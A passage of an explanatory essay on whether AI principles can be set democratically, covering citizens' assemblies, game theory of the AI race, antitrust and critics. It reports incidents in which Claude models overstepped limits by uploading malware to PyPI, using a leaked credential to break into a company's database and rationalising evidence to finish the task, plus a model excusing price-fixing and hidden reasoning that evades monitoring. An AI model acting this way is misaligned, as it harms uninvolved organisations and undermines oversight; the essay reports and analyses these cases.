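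However, Kutasov and colleagues used only a few tests and fairly old models. They write that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, was gloomier. It says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

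The two accounts are compatible. Some methods carry over much better than others, and even the good ones leave gaps that nobody can predict. These gaps may also be getting harder to find. A model's written reasoning is one of the main things researchers read when they look for misbehaviour, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

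In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### When Claude attacked real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

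In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. The model kept writing that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic at first believed the models had made an honest mistake, but changed its view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing its task, and had been willing to risk harm to finish it.

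Almost everyone agrees that an AI should not break into an innocent company's database. The attack would still have happened even if a citizens' assembly had unanimously endorsed that rule. Anthropic's assessment also mentions that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business test, though it had earlier called the practice unethical. A model can evidently state a principle, apply it correctly to others, and then break it.

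The principles had some influence all the same. A research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when researchers added hints that it didn't.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this serious. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised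 actions on the internet during a test where it was supposed to have access.

Yudkowsky's objection is therefore partly out of date. Written principles now shape trained models, so a different list would produce a somewhat different model. But he is still right that agreeing on principles can't make a model follow them reliably. More discussion of whether AI should attack innocent companies wouldn't have helped Anthropic, but better training, better tests and a properly disconnected computer would have.

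### Technical choices that depend on values

Some decisions that look like engineering can't be made on technical grounds alone. Suppose a company can set a filter for dangerous requests at one of two levels. The first blocks 95% of requests from criminals and 5% of those from legitimate security researchers. The second blocks 99% of the criminals' requests and 30% of the researchers'. Engineers can measure these rates, but they have no special expertise in judging how many legitimate requests it is worth blocking to stop one more from a criminal. The answer also depends on whether the criminals want to deface websites or shut down hospitals.

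The order in which a model obeys people is another such choice. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* asks who should have the final say once AI systems do much of the work in the economy and the army. If the company has the final say and its rules name the chief executive as the final authority, the chief executive could carry out a coup. If the government has it, a disputed election may leave it unclear who the government is. The essay also considers giving the final say to the written specification, the moral law, the average person or humanity's extrapolated volition. Each option needs a different kind of training, and no experiment can show which is right.

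Developers have to decide when a model should refuse its operator, and training data already contains answers to that question. To produce better training examples, Kutasov and colleagues temporarily gave Claude extra instructions. The most successful set took a quite cautious position on civil disobedience and told Claude to object openly to a rule it found unjust, argue for changing it, and then leave the final decision to humans.

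Suppose a general orders an AI system to fire on peaceful protesters. It could obey, refuse and let the army switch it off, or pretend to obey and sabotage the weapons. Refusing openly has major advantages. The general can't count on the AI to obey every order, and people can still correct an AI whose judgement is bad. But the army could replace the system with a more obedient one, and some people would want it to do more than refuse. Others would worry that an AI that can refuse a general might also refuse during a real invasion.

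People who disagree about this might still agree that an AI should accept being shut down by a legitimate authority, but they would then have to specify who that authority is. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model accepted its own shutdown after noting that the company's chief executive had approved it. Legitimate authority is easy to identify within a company, but a general who had taken power in a coup would also claim to have it.

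## Would an agreement bind the people who build AI?

A public agreement on AI principles would not bind anybody by itself. Companies and governments could ignore it, even if the public were nearly unanimous, unless a legislature turned it into law or a company gave outsiders the power to enforce it. So far, organisers have mostly promised to consider the public's recommendations and kept the final decision for themselves.

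### What became of the recommendations

In May 2026 California opened its first statewide deliberation on AI through Engaged California, which the state's Office of Data and Innovation manages. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, anyone could answer questions about how AI affects their work and the economy, and suggest what the government should do. In the second, a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would discuss the ideas live. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants in total, in a state of about 39 million people. They were volunteers, and the state planned to pick the discussion groups from them by lottery, so people with strong views about AI were probably overrepresented.

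Three themes had the most support, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026): making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. None is mainly about jobs, although the official topic was jobs and the economy.

An executive order in May directed state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. The departments decide for themselves what is practicable. The order was also about preparing for job losses and other disruption to the workforce, so it's unclear what it requires when Californians ask for AI companies to be liable for harm.

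Five weeks after the results came out, the state published much tougher proposals, which are not yet law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training and after release, and powers to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These overlap with what participants wanted, but that doesn't show that participants influenced them. Newsom had ordered new safety plans on 18 September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), almost a month before the public's report appeared. The state agency that wrote the proposals consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The agency also helps develop Engaged California, so its staff may well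 have used the results, but outsiders can't tell.

A bill, AB 2103, would make such influence easier to trace. It would require the Office of Data and Innovation to report each year on the outcomes of every deliberation and on what had happened to the previous year's recommendations, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A committee backed the bill by seven votes to none in June and sent it to the appropriations committee, according to LegiScan's *Comments*. No one would have to adopt a recommendation, but quietly ignoring one would be more awkward. The state has some reason to ignore them, because the politicians who want to get tougher on AI also depend on proceeds from AI stocks to support the state budget (Walters, 2026, *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*).

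The European Union's latest citizens' panel is too recent to judge. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states spent three months deliberating on how to protect democracy, with AI as one of several topics. They finished on 22 November 2026 and gave 23 recommendations to a vice-president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The Commission's statement, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, does not commit it to adopting any of them, and none could have become a rule by early December.

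Taiwan has gone further. In 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about scam advertisements that used deepfakes of famous people. Thousands volunteered, and the ministry chose 447 of them by lottery to deliberate online. About 85% supported a package of three measures: labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for victims' losses, and slowing down the services of platforms that didn't comply. Parliament then passed a law with support from several parties, though it might have acted anyway, since the scams were costing people a lot of money. The subject also made agreement and enforcement easier. Hardly anyone defends scam advertisements, and Taiwan can punish a platform that shows them to Taiwanese users, but it can't punish an American company for training a model too quickly.

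AI companies have given up even less power. OpenAI's staff reviewed the public's preferences and made the final decisions. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a little over two years after its experiment with the public. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it, with input from Claude and a few outside experts but not from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. She also advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic inputs, and thinks it never came close to what a company of that reach could do.

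### Why companies that want to slow down keep going

Americans largely agree about the pace of AI development, but this has had little effect on federal policy. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, cites five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded their questions differently, so the range doesn't measure changes in opinion. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, blames a handful of unaccountable executives and officials who make the decisions in private.

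Some of those executives say they want to slow down too. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI models and promised independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Landemore and Tang argue that the executives still can't simply stop racing. Each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation at home.

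Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. Here the stag is development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country can gain by racing.

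The table gives invented payoffs for one of two players.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 3 | 3 |

If a company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so pacing is the better choice only if *p* is above three-quarters. Two companies that would both prefer to pace together will still race if each is only 70% sure that the other will pace. Agreement is harder with more companies, because a single company that races removes the benefit of pacing for the rest. A company with four rivals that decide independently would need to be about 93% sure of each one.

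Landemore and Tang propose assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every side trusts. Verification can raise *p*, and it can also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. Suppose inspectors would expose a racing rival early enough for you to partly catch up, so that you get 2 instead of 0. The expected payoff from pacing is then 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 3 when *p* is above one-half.

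The proposed witness is a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. Its members would have no company or military programme to protect, so a government might believe them when it wouldn't believe a rival's inspectors. But they would depend on technical inspectors to examine data centres, and the American and Chinese governments would both have to let those inspectors in. China's government would also have to convince Americans that its citizens could speak freely at the assembly, and many Americans would doubt that.

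### When trust is not enough

In the stag hunt, a player would rather pace with a rival than beat one. But the payoff for racing against a rival who paces might instead be 5, because the winner would gain a lasting military or commercial advantage.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 5 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives you a higher payoff if your rival paces (5 rather than 4) and if your rival races (3 rather than 0), so it is the better choice however much you trust them. Both players end up with 3, although each would get 4 if both paced. Even if a perfectly reliable inspector reports that your rival is pacing, racing is still better for you.

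Donald Trump seems to see the race this way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, in a remark that Hendrix quotes. Landemore and Tang disagree because they think a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. Who is right depends partly on how dangerous racing is. A government that values a safe victory at 5 and a disaster at 0 will prefer pacing together only if it thinks racing has more than a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of 20%, so two governments could be playing different games, and one of them would be wrong to assume that the other only needed reassurance.

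Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies see their situation as a stag hunt. Employees of several AI companies signed an open letter about being able to pace the frontier. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and Anthropic's chief executive, and Anthropic itself supported the letter. But supporting the ability to slow down is easier than slowing down, and someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also want their rivals to slow down.

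A penalty can turn the second game back into the first. A penalty of 1.5 for racing against a rival who paces lowers the racer's payoff from 5 to 3.5. Pacing together then becomes the better choice, provided each side is more than about 86% sure the other will pace. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect on average. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, says enforcement might involve monitoring AI chips and giving the other parties a way to shut down data centres remotely if one party breaks the agreement.

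An assembly can't do any of this. In her earlier plan for a global AI constitution, Landemore suggests milder penalties, such as denying countries that refuse to take part access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. These would hurt countries that depend on others for their chips, but would do much less harm to the United States, one of the two countries that most need to be deterred.

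### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Six days after the executives' statements, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

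US antitrust law generally requires plaintiffs to prove an agreement, and companies may independently reach the same opinion and say so in public. Musk's three words of approval are weak evidence of a cartel. But even if the suit fails, it points to a difficulty for the stag hunt solution. More definite promises between companies provide better assurance, but they also look more like an agreement to hold back a product.

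Approval from a citizens' assembly would not give the companies legal protection, but a law requiring all of them to slow down would, because they would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Regulators could also take the smaller step of issuing guidance on what companies may discuss. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) welcomed such guidance but opposed a formal exemption.

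### A place for citizens at the UN

Supporters of public deliberation also want it to have a permanent role in diplomacy. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to build local assemblies and global citizen deliberation into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to regulate the technology. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. Connected by Data, which convened Britain's People's Panel, is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

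The campaign's white paper, as summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that AI governance without the public will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had made a similar case after the Paris summit, which included very few public voices. They reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though its first topic would be climate change.

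Even complete success would not by itself produce a binding rule. The citizens' recommendations would go to a forum for discussion, governments would have to negotiate an agreement based on them, and each government would then have to regulate its own companies. The campaign could still help at the forum, because diplomats would hear what the public wants before they settle their positions.

### Is it only public relations?

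An organisation that consults the public without promising anything can easily gain good publicity. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* summarises work by Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam on online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. They warn that such platforms can produce plenty of engagement but no real influence unless institutions commit to using the results. California's officials evidently know about this criticism, since they advertised Engaged California as "not just another comment box that disappears into the void".

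Advisory exercises sometimes matter. Ireland's assembly on abortion was only advisory, but it led to a binding referendum. It is useful to check what an organiser commits to before knowing the result.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes the Democracy Levels, a set of milestones for how far decisions about AI have moved from one organisation's sole authority to a democratic process. Most exercises on AI so far belong near the bottom, because the organiser chose the question and could ignore the answer. An AI company could move up in stages, promising first to answer every recommendation in public, then to adopt recommendations unless it publishes a reason not to, and eventually to let an independent body choose the questions and make binding decisions.

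More public power isn't always better, though. If the results of OpenAI's study had been binding, the company would have had to allow tailored political persuasion, despite the danger of mass manipulation. Binding power makes more sense when participants must first study the consequences. *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes giving 100 representative Americans three months of training and two-year terms on a council. They would then select three AI constitutions from a pool instead of drafting their own. This would reduce the risk of unworkable rules, but AI companies would write some of the constitutions in the pool, and industry experts would help compile the training.

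### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks more public participation is the wrong goal. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that the demand for it rests on weak grounds, because decisions about AI don't generally need the special justification that a state needs when it coerces people. He also argues that more participation would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that create injustice, and be morally short-sighted. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives who already make and carry out public decisions.

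His first objection is convincing for much of what a chatbot does. A company doesn't need a public mandate to choose a cheerful tone, because people who dislike it can use another chatbot. The objection is much less convincing for a system that might kill people who never agreed to use it. Dickens makes a similar distinction. He opposes letting a majority decide what everyone's AI should do, but wishes people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence. The campaigners who demand "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence are asking for something like that vote.

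On duplication, Himmelreich can point out that voters already elect governments that can regulate AI. Supporters of deliberation can reply that an election combines hundreds of issues, so a voter who wants slower AI development may have to vote for a candidate who opposes slowing it. The worry about resources is fair, because people with spare time and an interest in technology are more likely to take part. Organisers can pay participants and choose them by lottery, but this makes each exercise more expensive.

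Himmelreich's alternative relies on government agencies, which, unlike assemblies, can enforce their decisions. A regulator with the shutdown power that California's experts recommend could stop a company. The two approaches could also work well together. An assembly could recommend when the regulator should use that power, and the legislature could require the regulator to explain any departure from the recommendation.

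### Is deliberation too slow?

Engaged California took about five months from its launch to its published results, and the European panel took three. California's experts needed only two months to turn the governor's order into proposals. AI developers can release several models in that time.

Landemore's three tiers are partly a reply to this objection, since the first would take only months. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* replies that an assembly could set the limits on emergency action in advance. This works for emergencies that people can foresee in outline, such as an AI system that resists being shut down. It works less well for surprises, where officials would have to decide whether a rule written for a different kind of event applied.

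Deliberation may not be the slowest step. California had the public's report five weeks before it published the experts' proposals, but neither has become law. A global agreement could take far longer to gain any force. Landemore compares her AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court could enforce but which gained weight over decades. The UN adopted that declaration in 1948, and the two main treaties that made its principles legally binding did not take effect until 1976. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, an agreement that gains force that slowly will come too late to affect how companies build it.
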